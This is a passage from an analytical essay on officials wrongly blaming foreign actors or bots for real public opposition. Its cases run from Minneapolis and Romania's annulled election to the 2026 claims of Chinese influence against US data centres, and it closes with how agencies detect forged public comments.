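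Internal messages came out five years later in the Twitter Files, a series that journalists wrote from company records after Elon Musk bought Twitter. *THREAD*, the fourteenth instalment, quotes Yoel Roth, who dealt with manipulation of the platform. Roth had looked at the accounts behind the first 50 tweets with the hashtag and found that none showed any sign of ties to Russia. Another message describes the engagement that spread the hashtag as "overwhelmingly organic" and driven by prominent accounts such as WikiLeaks and the Republican congressman Steve King. The journalists chose which messages to publish, and Twitter's full analysis is not public, so a small Russian contribution remains possible, but not one big enough to explain the hashtag's popularity.

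Twitter staff had also warned the office of a third Democrat, Senator Richard Blumenthal, that they did not believe the accounts were bots, but he still published a letter on the subject.

The label did not prevent the memo's release. The committee's Republican majority voted to release it on 29 January, and it became public on 2 February. Feinstein and Schiff considered the memo misleading, but even if it was, they could have been mistaken about who wanted to read it.

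### Out-of-state rioters in Minneapolis

After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, there were peaceful protests and several nights of arson and looting. On 30 May, Governor Tim Walz said that as many as 80% of the people causing the destruction might have come from outside Minnesota. The mayors of Minneapolis and St. Paul made similar statements at the same press conference (Jacobson, 2020, *How a false claim about out-of-state protesters traveled from Minnesota officials*), and St. Paul's mayor, Melvin Carter, had arrest data that seemed to support them.

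Reporters checked the jail roster the same day. FOX 9's *Jail records show most arrested in Minneapolis riots have Minnesota addresses* covers 45 people, six with addresses in other states and one with no address listed. Carter admitted his data had been wrong.

The records are imperfect. A police spokesman said people sometimes give false details when arrested, and Time notes that the sheriff's log did not specify who had been at a protest. But if 80% of those 45 people were outsiders, there would be 36 of them. Even counting the person with no address, 29 of the 38 who gave Minnesota addresses would have had to be lying. Outsiders could also have been better at avoiding arrest, though nobody offered evidence of this. Time cites an analysis of charges for riot, unlawful assembly and burglary that also found mostly in-state addresses.

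A few outsiders did come and commit violence. One was a Texan from the Boogaloo Bois, a loose anti-government movement, who fired 13 rounds into a Minneapolis police station and later pleaded guilty to rioting. Cases like his made the governor's claim easier to believe, though he was one person in a crowd of thousands.

The claim spread quickly, and politicians used it to blame different groups. Walz had blamed the violence partly on the far right. President Trump repeated the 80% figure and blamed "ANTIFA and the Radical Left". Attorney General William Barr also blamed far-left extremists but offered no evidence, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) noted.

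None of these officials said that the peaceful protests were fake. Barr accused radicals of hijacking them, and Walz may well have meant to protect the protesters' reputation by separating them from the people setting fires. The claim's effect on decisions is hard to isolate, because Walz was mobilising the whole state National Guard at the time and the burning buildings were reason enough for that. Trump did use the mistaken claim about who was in the streets to threaten federal action, and it gave him a legal argument for sending in federal officers because crossing state lines to incite violence is a federal crime.

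### When the foreign operation was real

Two American cases are harder to judge because there was strong evidence of foreign activity. During the 2016 presidential campaign, the Internet Research Agency, the Russian operation behind the two rival protests in Houston, ran Facebook and Instagram accounts that posed as Black activists. The best known, Blacktivist, had about 360,000 likes by the time Facebook removed it, more than the verified Black Lives Matter page. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2019 that the agency had targeted African Americans more than any other group. Some accounts encouraged Black voters to stay home on election day or vote for a minor candidate.

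The Russian-run Blacktivist pages posted about real police killings to people who were already angry about them. Black Lives Matter began in 2013, before the pages existed. The operators amplified the movement to reach its supporters with a different message, and most of their followers presumably never knew who ran the pages. An official could have correctly called the pages fake, but it would have been a mistake to dismiss the 360,000 people who liked them, apart from any fake accounts among them.

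Houston was a little different because the operators did cause the event. No American had planned it, and nobody would have gathered at the Islamic centre that day without the operators' advertising. But they did not cause the opinions that people on each side brought with them, so whether outsiders were responsible depends on whether one means that afternoon's protest or the grievance behind it.

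The exposure of the Russian pages made later guesses more believable. On 31 May 2020, the day after Walz's press conference, the former national security adviser Susan Rice told CNN that the unrest over Floyd's death looked like something "right out of the Russian playbook". Rice no longer saw intelligence reports and was reasoning from past experience. The liar's dividend arose here without anyone lying, because a true story from 2016 lent credibility to an unsupported suspicion four years later.

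On 9 July 2024, Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, reported that people tied to Iran's government had in recent weeks been trying to take advantage of protests against the war in Gaza. She said they had posed as activists online, encouraged protests and in some cases given protesters money. She added that Americans taking part might not know they were dealing with a foreign government, and that the intelligence gave no reason to doubt that these Americans were expressing their own views in good faith.

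Haines gave no figures for the money or the number of recipients, so the public could not judge the scale. The activity she described was recent, whereas the protests had been going on since October 2023 and had peaked on university campuses in April and May. The war itself is enough to explain most of the earlier protests.

On 24 July the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, left out Haines's qualification when he told Congress that "for all we know" Iran was funding the demonstration outside the building, and called such protesters Iran's "useful idiots". Her report of Iranian payments gave him some basis for mentioning the money, but he offered no evidence connecting it with that crowd.

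### Romania's annulled presidential election

In none of the earlier cases did officials throw out votes that people had cast. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election. The events took thirteen days:

| Date in 2024 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 24 November | Călin Georgescu, an independent far-right candidate whom polls had underrated, wins the first round with 22.94% |
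| 28 November | The Supreme Council of National Defence reports cyberattacks and says that TikTok gave one candidate massive exposure |
| 2 December | After a recount, the Constitutional Court confirms the first-round results |
| 4 December | President Klaus Iohannis declassifies the intelligence services' notes |
| 6 December | The court annuls the whole election, two days before the run-off |

The Constitutional Court of Romania (2024) ruled unanimously and on its own initiative. The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) summarises the Romanian court's reasons. The Romanian court held that voters have a right to accurate information and to protection from unlawful influence. It found that social media algorithms had aggressively promoted one candidate, and that voters could not tell his material was part of a campaign because it lacked the labels the law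 requires on election advertising. It found that this gave him an unfair advantage over the other candidates. He had also declared that he spent nothing, which the intelligence notes contradicted. The court concluded that these faults had affected the election from beginning to end.

Dobrescu's (2025) summary in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* uses the phrase "vote rigging", which is misleading in English. The court found that campaigners had manipulated the opinions of people who then voted. It did not find ballot stuffing or invented voters, and its own recount had just confirmed the totals. The ruling also mentioned artificial intelligence, but most of its reasoning concerned unlabelled promotion and undeclared money.

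Romania's defence council had spoken of attacks by "State and non-State actors", and many people took the annulment of the 2024 presidential election to be a response to Moscow. *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, first describes the campaign as "possibly supported by Russia" and two sentences later calls the case proof of Russia's ability and willingness to interfere. *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election* (2025), a legal study, likewise describes the ruling as a response to intelligence about large-scale foreign disinformation.

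#### The critics

The day after the ruling, Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called it extreme and asked what could have changed in the four days since the same court had refused to annul the first round. In that time, intelligence assessments had been declassified, and Georgescu had no chance to contest them before the court relied on them. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone and should state exactly what evidence shows a violation.

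Another objection, made by the Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR), a far-right opposition party, is that the court had no proof of a fraud that would have changed the order of the candidates. Mediafax's *Laura Gherasim, deputat AUR, răspuns la punctul de vedere al Administrației Prezidențiale* (2026) sets out this argument, which is self-interested but deserves an answer. Georgescu had about 2.12 million votes and the third-placed candidate about 1.77 million. Georgescu would have missed the run-off if around 350,000 of his voters, or one in six, had stayed at home, or if a smaller number had switched to a rival. Online promotion might have produced that many votes, since few people had heard of Georgescu a month before the election, but the court did not estimate the number.

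Defenders of the ruling can reply that it did not need to, because the rules on labelling and spending protect the fairness of the contest and a candidate who breaks them badly enough should not keep the result, whatever its size. That would resemble honest discounting if the court had applied a known rule to everybody. But no earlier ruling had made cancellation the penalty for unlabelled videos, and the court examined only one candidate's promotion in detail.

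In February 2025, the European Court of Human Rights declared Georgescu's application inadmissible. The European Convention's right to free elections covers the choice of a legislature, and the court found that Romania's president has too little lawmaking power to count as part of one. It therefore did not rule on Georgescu's account of the facts or on whether the evidence justified annulling the election.

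#### What investigators have found since

In December 2024 the Romanian outlet Snoop reported, citing the tax authority, that the National Liberal Party had paid for a TikTok campaign whose hashtag ended up promoting Georgescu. The party, which belonged to the governing coalition, denied that it had meant to help him. If the report is right, some of what officials treated as suspicious outside support came from one of Georgescu's domestic opponents.

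Prosecutors also sent Georgescu to trial in September 2025 over an alleged plot to provoke violence after the annulment. The prosecutor general said that Russia had waged a hybrid campaign, a mix of cyberattacks and covert influence, against Romania. Georgescu denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 a court placed him under house arrest in a separate fraud case worth more than €1 million, according to Elbers's *2024* (2026). These cases may show that he broke the law, but they don't establish how many votes the TikTok promotion won.

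In November 2026 President Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election, said that the court had not annulled the vote because of Russian influence. Popescu's *Nicușor Dan* (2026) reports that he gave undeclared campaign spending as the reason. Hours later he clarified that he had been describing only the legal basis, and that Russia had still tried to manipulate the election (ACTMedia, *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference*, 2026). Both statements can be true, but for two years many Romanians had believed that they lost their votes because of foreign interference, and the government had not worked hard to correct them.

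Dan had promised a full report on the annulment about eighteen months earlier. Elbers writes that he has since suggested there may not be a separate one, and has pointed to a wider review of Russian influence over the past decade. AUR published its own report in November, with a title about the cancelled votes of 9.4 million citizens (Veridica, *AUR prezintă propriul raport despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*). The president's office replied that the report "brings no new arguments to the legal debate" (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment*).

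Prosecutors opened a criminal file in July 2026 after 600 complaints about the annulment (Marin, 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*). The file concerns the events and does not yet name a suspect. In an interview on the second anniversary of the annulment, Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called the decision a black stain on the court's history (Novacovici, 2026, *Anularea alegerilor rămâne o pată neagră în istoria Curții Constituționale*). The court's current president, Simina Tănăsescu, had said a month earlier that the ruling drew the world's attention to the risks of digital technology and AI (Ilie, 2026, *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*). A political scientist said in another interview that it was still unclear what state institutions had known about Georgescu's campaign before the vote (Ungureanu,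 2026, *Ce am văzut la anularea alegerilor a fost disperarea instituțiilor statului*).

The best evidence about the voters comes from the repeat election in May 2025, which officials had barred Georgescu from contesting. AUR's leader, George Simion, campaigned as his ally and won 41% in the first round, nearly twice Georgescu's share in the annulled vote, before losing the run-off to Dan with about 46%. Some of that support must have come from anger at the annulment, and Simion already had a party and a following of his own. Even so, the results make it hard to conclude that TikTok created the demand for a candidate like Georgescu.

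### Why the presence of outsiders proves so little

Most of the weak claims in these cases share an error. Officials had evidence, or thought they had, that outsiders had joined or promoted a movement, and they treated it as evidence that the outsiders had caused it. The FCC's claim of a cyberattack is the exception, because there were no outsiders.

Bayes' rule explains why the inference fails. Before looking at any accounts, suppose an analyst puts the chance that foreigners created a particular protest movement at 5%. If they did, traces of their activity will certainly turn up. But foreign states prefer to promote movements that are already large, so suppose traces also turn up in 60% of home-grown ones. After finding them, the analyst should put the chance of a foreign origin at

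$$\frac{0.05\times 1}{0.05\times 1+0.95\times 0.6}\approx 0.08$$

The discovery raises the estimate from 5% to 8%. It would be serious for the people who protect elections, but it gives a legislator little reason to ignore the protesters. If traces appeared in only 1% of home-grown movements, the same discovery would raise the estimate to 84%. An official who blames foreigners is in effect assuming that such traces are rare, but the record since 2016 suggests that they are common.

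Other kinds of evidence separate cause from amplification better. Timing is often the easiest to check, and outsiders who arrived after a movement had grown cannot have started it. Money is much stronger evidence when it paid for something the movement could not have done otherwise, such as transport for most of a crowd, than when a few activists received small sums. It also helps to see whether the movement continues after the outsiders leave. Facebook removed the Internet Research Agency's Black activist pages in 2017. Three years later, polls suggested that between 15 and 26 million Americans took part in the protests over George Floyd's death, which is not what one would expect if the movement had depended on Russian operators.

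Officials can acknowledge a foreign operation without blaming it for everything. Haines described what Iran was doing and also said that the protesters were sincere. That kind of statement is less satisfying to someone who wants the protesters to go away, and it requires more evidence than simply calling a protest "foreign". Evidence about timing, money and what happens after outsiders withdraw would also help in assessing the 2026 dispute over whether foreign influence lies behind opposition to American data centres.

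## The 2026 dispute over foreign influence and opposition to US data centres

AI companies run their systems in data centres, which use a lot of electricity and need water for cooling. In 2025 and 2026, residents across the United States fought plans to build new ones near their homes, and some investors and politicians said China was behind the opposition. People in China had in fact posted propaganda against American data centres, so the case resembles the Russian-run Black activist pages more than the FCC's imaginary cyberattack. The dispute is about how much difference the propaganda made.

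### What the polls measured

Gallup first asked Americans about local AI data centres in March 2026, modelling the question on one it has long asked about nuclear power plants. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% would oppose an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% who would oppose a nuclear plant. In the same weeks, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that only 49% opposed local data centres.

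The Annenberg and Gallup results probably differ because of the answer choices. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), people could say that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and about 30% did so in the spring. Almost nobody is in the middle in Gallup's figures. In a third survey, the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, researchers asked 3,200 adults whether they would "favor or oppose the construction of a new data center in your local area", and 65% were opposed.

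Two pollsters asked about local data centres more than once, which gives better evidence of a change in opinion. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites two surveys by one of them, the climate news outlet Heatmap.

| Pollster | When | Oppose | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmap (registered voters) | August 2025 | Evenly split | Evenly split |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% |
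| Gallup | 2–18 March 2026 | 71% | About a quarter |
| Heatmap | May 2026 | 71% | 21% |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 61% | 14% |

Opposition rose quickly, then, and people who found the speed suspicious had a real change to explain.

### Who blamed China

At an event in May 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said of opposition to data centres, "It's not organic and local, some of this is foreign-sourced dark money." Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) found the same idea spreading among wealthy technology investors, many of whom had invested in AI.

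On 4 June, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two colleagues wrote to the director of the FBI and to David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who lead the president's council of science advisers. Gizmodo (2026) quotes them as seeing "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns", and they asked for a briefing by 18 June. E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* describes that evidence as funding relationships, overlapping messages and ideological alignment. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports that the members also cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia. That figure covers all opposition campaigns, so it does not show how much of the disruption, if any, resulted from foreign influence.

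President Trump rejected the theory the same afternoon. The Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026) quotes him saying of China, "they do things to us, and we do things to them".

Other Republicans continued to make the claim, some more cautiously than others. On 10 June, Senator Cotton of Arkansas asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts against American AI infrastructure, but also wrote that Americans "certainly have valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources (Cotton, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, likewise accepted in a committee statement that people had legitimate questions (*Moolenaar*, 2026). In August, Senator Tommy Tuberville, the Republican candidate for governor of Alabama, told business leaders that "we're getting a lot of negative propaganda from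 China" (Alabama Daily News, 2026). His Democratic opponent was proposing a one-year moratorium on new data centres.

### Kevin O'Leary and the two Utah groups

In April 2026, Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, announced plans for Stratos, a data centre campus on 40,000 acres of Box Elder County, Utah. On 4 May the county commissioners walked out of a packed public meeting, where protesters were shouting "Shame!" and "Cowards!", and voted online to let the project go ahead. After the vote, O'Leary claimed that more than 90% of the protesters were paid to attend and bused in, some from other states. Fortune (2026) noted that he offered no evidence and that the Salt Lake Tribune's reporting contradicted him.

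On 11 May O'Leary made a more specific accusation on Fox Business, saying his team had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese Communist Party. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a non-profit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that helps Democrats run for office. He said his team had looked into IP addresses. An IP address can be used to tell roughly where a device connects to the internet, but not who pays its owner. Even a perfect match could have placed some critics of the Utah project in the state, but could not have shown that they worked for the party.

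The non-profit answered with a statement headed *The only foreign interest in this data center is Kevin from Canada*. Because O'Leary had named his targets, journalists could check his claim, unlike Rasmussen's claim about unnamed environmental groups. A spokesperson for the non-profit said O'Leary had alleged that it received millions of dollars from China. The non-profit's tax documents showed revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in earlier years.

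Alliance for a Better Utah (2026) and three other plaintiffs later alleged in a legal complaint that O'Leary nevertheless repeated the accusation in at least ten media appearances, called it "irrefutable fact" and held up a chart that did not mention China. On 25 June, after receiving their legal demand, he posted that he had "no evidence" that China or its Communist Party funded the two groups or three people linked to them. Fox reported this and apologised.

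The plaintiffs sued O'Leary and Fox for defamation on 15 July. *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by…* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes O'Leary's lawyer, who called the suit a "cash grab" and looked forward to uncovering the facts about "the misinformation campaign against the data center in Utah". O'Leary had withdrawn his accusation against the groups he named, but his side still claimed that somebody was running a campaign.

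O'Leary changed his defence in September, when he and Fox asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that no "reasonable viewer" had taken his words as fact (Banta, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary argues no ‘reasonable viewer’ took his Chinese influence claims*). Yet a Utah senator had apologised in June for sharing the claim, saying "I was duped". In October Taylor Knuth, a former executive director of the non-profit, filed a separate suit against O'Leary and Fox (Huntsman, 2026, *Another Utah Resident Sues Kevin O’Leary*).

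O'Leary said in June that he had no evidence of the funding, which is enough to make his accusation an opportunistic dismissal. What he believed in May is for the court to consider, if it matters to the case.

### What foreign operators did

On 10 June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gave the first detailed account of a covert Chinese campaign against data centres. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote prompts in Chinese and posed as Americans. The users probably worked for a private technology company that served provincial governments in China. Their requests included comic strips about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available in future years. The strips blamed data centres for rising prices, and accounts on X posted them beside links to genuine news stories.

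The same users also harassed Chinese dissidents abroad, and they uploaded a document explaining how to build believable Facebook personas, keep backup accounts and avoid detection. They were professionals, and their work on data centres was one of several jobs.

X made its own announcement on 27 August, saying it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. Of these, 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about American AI and energy policy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". Renée DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at Stanford, thinks X and OpenAI had found partly the same operation. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, she complains that X did not disclose how many people saw the posts or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing, and that politicians were already talking as if all 200,000 had attacked data centres.

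In *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), Alethea, a company that sells analysis of online threats, counted roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June 2026. It also found that people in Bangladesh ran Facebook groups with names such as "Life in Oklahoma" and filled them with AI-generated pictures, and that a Russian operation published invented stories on counterfeit news sites. The invented stories Alethea describes were about a data centre in Armenia.

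Most of the rest was not invented. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, reviewed the examples and found mainly reposted American journalism, such as thermal footage filmed by the US broadcaster PBS and reports on electricity bills from Reuters and the New York Times. Alethea did not dispute this. It told Richards that foreign operators often don't fabricate material, probably because they have realised they don't need to.

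### The money behind some activist groups

A second accusation concerns funding. *Foreign Influence in the Campaign Against American AI* (2026), published by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates for the cryptocurrency industry, traces money from Neville Roy Singham. Singham is an American businessman who lives in Shanghai, and the institute calls him aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. Entities he controlled gave $278 million to six American non-profits between 2017 and 2023. One was the anti-war group CodePink, which has since campaigned against data centres and gets about a quarter of its budget from his network.

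The institute lists 21 local campaigns in 14 states in which the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small American party, took part. It counts ten local moratoria, one permanent ban and four rejected or abandoned projects among the results, and puts the investment delayed, reduced or blocked at $23.6 billion.

These figures need some care. The PSL isn't one of the six non-profits that received the $278 million, so the money alone doesn't connect Singham to the campaigns. Masley describes the link as an overlap in leadership between the party and groups that Singham funds. The total includes $12 billion for a single project in DeForest, Wisconsin, and $3.6 billion for a campus near Tucson that its developers moved to land outside the city. The institute also counts more than $2 billion that foreign-tied charities have given to American advocacy groups of all kinds, which may deserve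 scrutiny but is hardly evidence about China, since most of it came from the charities of Swiss and British billionaires.

### Whether the activity came first

If foreign operators caused the opposition, their work should have started before it. The institute's own list of local decisions, set beside the known foreign activity, gives this order:

| Date | Opposition in the United States | Foreign activity |
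| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Tucson's council votes 7–0 against annexing land for a $3.6 billion campus | |
| September 2025 | Google withdraws a $1 billion project in Franklin Township, Indiana, minutes before a vote it was about to lose | |
| October 2025 | | China's state broadcaster blames data centres for energy prices in a video |
| December 2025 | Chandler, Arizona, votes 7–0 against a $2 billion project, and more than 230 groups demand a national moratorium | |
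| January 2026 | DeForest calls its $12 billion campus "not feasible" | Fake accounts post the capacity auction strips |

Councils were unanimously rejecting projects months before the covert posts appeared. In Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, support for building new ones fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026, so much of the decline there may also have come before the posts. But the posts appeared before the 12-point rise that Annenberg measured between spring and summer, so the timing alone doesn't rule out that they contributed to it.

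Alethea began monitoring in January 2026, so its count of state-media mentions can't show whether foreign coverage led or followed American anger. The PSL, by contrast, was already organising in several of the places in the table during 2025, and the accusation against it passes this test.

### Whether it reached anyone

Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, checked X's claim after the announcement. He took an obscure hashtag, capacityauction, from the screenshots X had published and searched for it on a Clemson system that keeps data from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*).

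Linvill saw only part of the network. Each account in his records posted two or three times before X suspended it, and at that rate all 200 accounts would have made 400 to 600 posts. The posts he did not see may have done better, but there is little reason to expect it. In June, OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout", and because it needs data centres, it had no commercial reason to play down a Chinese campaign against them. According to DiResta, 84% of 705,864 tweets from six foreign networks that targeted the 2022 midterm elections received no likes.

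A rise of 12 points is roughly 30 million American adults. A few hundred posts that almost nobody read are very unlikely to have changed that many minds. X's announcement had 3.2 million views within days, so far more Americans heard about the Chinese posts from X than saw one. Harris noticed the same thing about the Internet Research Agency and the news coverage of it.

It is less clear how many people state media and the Facebook groups reached. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact". The Facebook pages probably have real readers, since 404 Media describes hundreds of them producing pictures of farmland with slogans against data centres mown into the fields. But an analyst at Graphika, a company that tracks social media, says in WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* that such pages may exist only to make money. A page owner in Bangladesh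 who profits from angering Oklahomans isn't engaged in foreign amplification in the sense used here unless a government is paying.

### Whether it fits who opposes data centres, and where

The covert strips concerned electricity prices at one grid operator, PJM, which serves parts of the eastern United States. Two of the earliest unanimous rejections were in Arizona, which PJM doesn't serve. Opponents also give many reasons that the strips did not mention. When Gallup asked in April why people objected, 18% mentioned water, 18% energy and 16% pollution, and about one in five said a data centre would spoil the area.

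Opposition also crosses party lines. *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (Roth, 2026) cites Gallup figures showing opposition among 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. Gallup found the highest opposition in the Midwest (76%) and the South (75%). *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026) reports that local officials have been resisting data centres even in Guthrie's heavily Republican district in Kentucky. A socialist party that won 167,772 votes in the 2024 presidential election is unlikely to have persuaded most Republicans to oppose data centres.

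One pattern does fit a social media campaign. In Annenberg's summer survey, opposition was highest among people under 30, at 70%, and fell to 57% among those over 64. In March, Gallup had found no meaningful difference by age. Young people may have been responding to a foreign campaign, or to the far larger amount of American material on the same platforms, where residents post videos of themselves at council meetings. Graphika's analyst says Americans are leading the online conversation.

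The Bitcoin Policy Institute counted at least 54 local moratoria by mid-May and found the PSL involved in only ten by the end of June. Even if all ten are among the 54, the institute recorded no PSL involvement in at least 44.

### The best case for concern

These tests are the strongest evidence against the idea that foreigners created the opposition, which few careful people believe. Alethea itself writes that foreign states "did not create this grievance". A more modest worry is that outsiders help turn a widespread opinion into a blocked project. Most people who dislike data centres never go to a zoning hearing, so a few trained organisers who print leaflets and book buses could matter a lot without changing anyone's mind. A poll wouldn't detect their work. In Prince George's County, Maryland, a PSL petition against a $5 billion project gained more than 20,000 signatures before the county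 paused its permits.

China also has a motive. Its government pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres, while its English-language media warn Americans about their energy bills. OpenAI says Chinese operators have also run fake accounts against foreign companies that mine rare earths, another industry Beijing considers strategic. The operations that companies catch are probably the clumsier ones. Linvill told NPR that he couldn't rule out quiet payments to influencers, but that China didn't need to make them because the people objecting were "real people with real passions".

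If the Singham network takes direction from Beijing, American law may require its members to register as foreign agents, and voters have a fair interest in knowing. None had registered when the institute published its findings, and prosecutors had not charged Singham. An investigation like the one Cotton requested is a reasonable way to find out. It could show what CodePink and its funders had concealed, but whether the 20,000 people who signed the Maryland petition live near the site does not depend on who collected their signatures.

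The argument about organisers is also weak at one step, because the council voted 7–0 and removing one group from the hall would probably still have left a clear majority against the project. In Monterey Park, California, the PSL's Los Angeles branch was one of six partners in a campaign for a permanent ban. The organisers may have got the ban onto the ballot, but about 86% of voters approved it in June 2026.

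### What officials did with the claim

Members of Congress have pointed to claims of foreign influence when asking for briefings and investigations. As late as 21 July, Gooden (2026), a Republican congressman from Texas, cited OpenAI and the Bitcoin Policy Institute in a letter to the Justice Department. No county, state or federal body is known to have approved a data centre, or set aside residents' comments, on the grounds that the opposition was foreign. The Box Elder commissioners can't have relied on O'Leary's story about Chinese cells, because they voted a week before he told it.

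Most decisions went against the data centres. By the time Annenberg published its summer survey, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres, and in August Indianapolis unanimously adopted a moratorium. In Utah, O'Leary cut the Stratos site to 20,000 acres, with building limited to half of that. Stuart Adams, the president of the state senate and a leading supporter of the project, lost his re-election bid in June after 20 years in the legislature. Two of the commissioners who had voted for the project lost their primaries.

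Those officials might have lost anyway, since they had backed an unpopular project. Still, their defeats are consistent with the idea that dismissing genuine opinion is riskier in a small county than in a national legislature. Guthrie's committee handles federal legislation on data centres and has a letter on file suggesting that foreigners are behind part of the opposition.

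## How an agency decides that a comment does not come from a person

An agency has good reason to set aside a comment that no person sent, whoever backs the campaign, and it has several ways to look for such comments. Whether it discounts comments honestly depends on how often its method mistakes a resident's comment for a machine's, and on whether it applies the method to both sides.

### What an agency owes a commenter

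When a US federal agency writes a rule, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires it to publish the proposal, accept comments from interested people and explain the final version. Courts have read this as requiring agencies to answer significant comments, meaning those that raise a point that could change the rule. An agency must respond to one engineer who writes that the filter in a proposed rule doesn't fit half the boilers in use, but it can use a single paragraph to answer 20,000 people who write only that they hate the rule. In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., wrote in *NRDC v. EPA* that a majority of commenters does not win by weight of numbers.

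It often doesn't matter to a federal agency who wrote a comment. A claim that a filter doesn't fit is true or false whoever wrote it, and an agency that ignored the claim because a chatbot had drafted it would risk losing in court. Authorship matters more when a comment is testimony. Max Weiss's invented social worker with 35 years of experience could have misled the Medicaid agency, because a reader would have believed the story based on who seemed to be telling it.

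California's rules are similar. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), state agencies must let any interested person submit written arguments on a proposed regulation, local councils must let the public speak on agenda items, and a body preparing an environmental report must consider comments that arrive on time. None of these rules requires a council to do what commenters ask.

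The number of comments still matters to elected boards. Most members of the South Coast air board, for example, are county supervisors, mayors or city councillors who will face voters again, so they can reasonably treat 20,000 emails as a rough warning. No statute sets how much weight they must give it. A court can order an agency to answer the argument about the filter, but it has no power over whether a supervisor believes that 20,000 people are angry. That makes elected boards the easiest target for both forged comments and false claims of forgery.

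### What the Administrative Conference advised

The Administrative Conference of the United States is a federal body that advises other agencies on procedure. In 2021, drawing on the report by Balla and colleagues, it adopted a recommendation called *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*. For mass comment campaigns, the Conference suggested that agencies use software to group identical comments, and said they could consider posting one representative copy. It also reminded them that people like to check that their own comment arrived.

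The Conference advised agencies to flag computer-generated comments or keep them apart from the others where feasible. It relied on victims to identify comments filed under stolen names. Agencies should let them report these comments, even after the deadline, and ask to have either the comment or their name removed. The Conference also told agencies to make their policies public.

If the worry is false dismissal, flagging a comment is better than deleting it, because its author or a reporter can still find it and dispute the label. Deleting it also removes the evidence that the agency was wrong. The Conference did not say how much the number of comments should count, which is the question an elected board cares about most.

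### Duplicates and metadata

Software usually finds near-identical comments by cutting each one into short overlapping runs of words. If two comments each contain 40 different five-word runs and share 30 of them, they contain 50 different runs in total, so their similarity is 30/50, or 0.6. An agency might group all comments that score above 0.5 and read one from each group.

Grouping comments by shared wording saves a lot of reading, but it identifies campaigns, not forgeries, as the form letters in the net neutrality docket showed. It also fails when a language model writes a different letter for each supporter, since two such letters may have hardly any five-word sequences in common. Newer tools compare meaning instead of wording and can group these letters, but they will also group letters from 300 neighbours who independently made the same complaint about lorries.

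Metadata is information about how a message travelled, such as the time it arrived and the address of the computer that sent it. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis by legislative staff in California, mentions that some agencies are considering flagging submissions that arrive in statistically improbable patterns. The FCC's imaginary cyberattack shows the risk of this approach, since a television programme, or a union that texts its members at noon, will produce an improbable pattern of real people. Agencies have good reason to use metadata to choose which batches to examine more closely, but it is a poor reason to reject a batch.

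### CAPTCHAs and calls to senders

A CAPTCHA stops simple scripts but does not check whose name is entered, so a person can pass the test and then type in a neighbour's details. Washington State's sign-in form had a CAPTCHA and still accepted entries in the names of the tax's own supporters.

A CAPTCHA may no longer stop software from submitting comments. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported that their image-recognition system solved every challenge from one of the most common tests, which asks users to pick out pictures of things like traffic lights. Harder puzzles would also keep out some residents, especially those with poor sight.

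Contacting the named senders is slower than the other methods, but it is the only one that directly checks whether they sent the comments. The difficulty is that many people don't reply. If the South Coast agency had rejected every comment whose sender didn't confirm it, it would have thrown out 170 of the 172 it checked, though it had evidence against only three.

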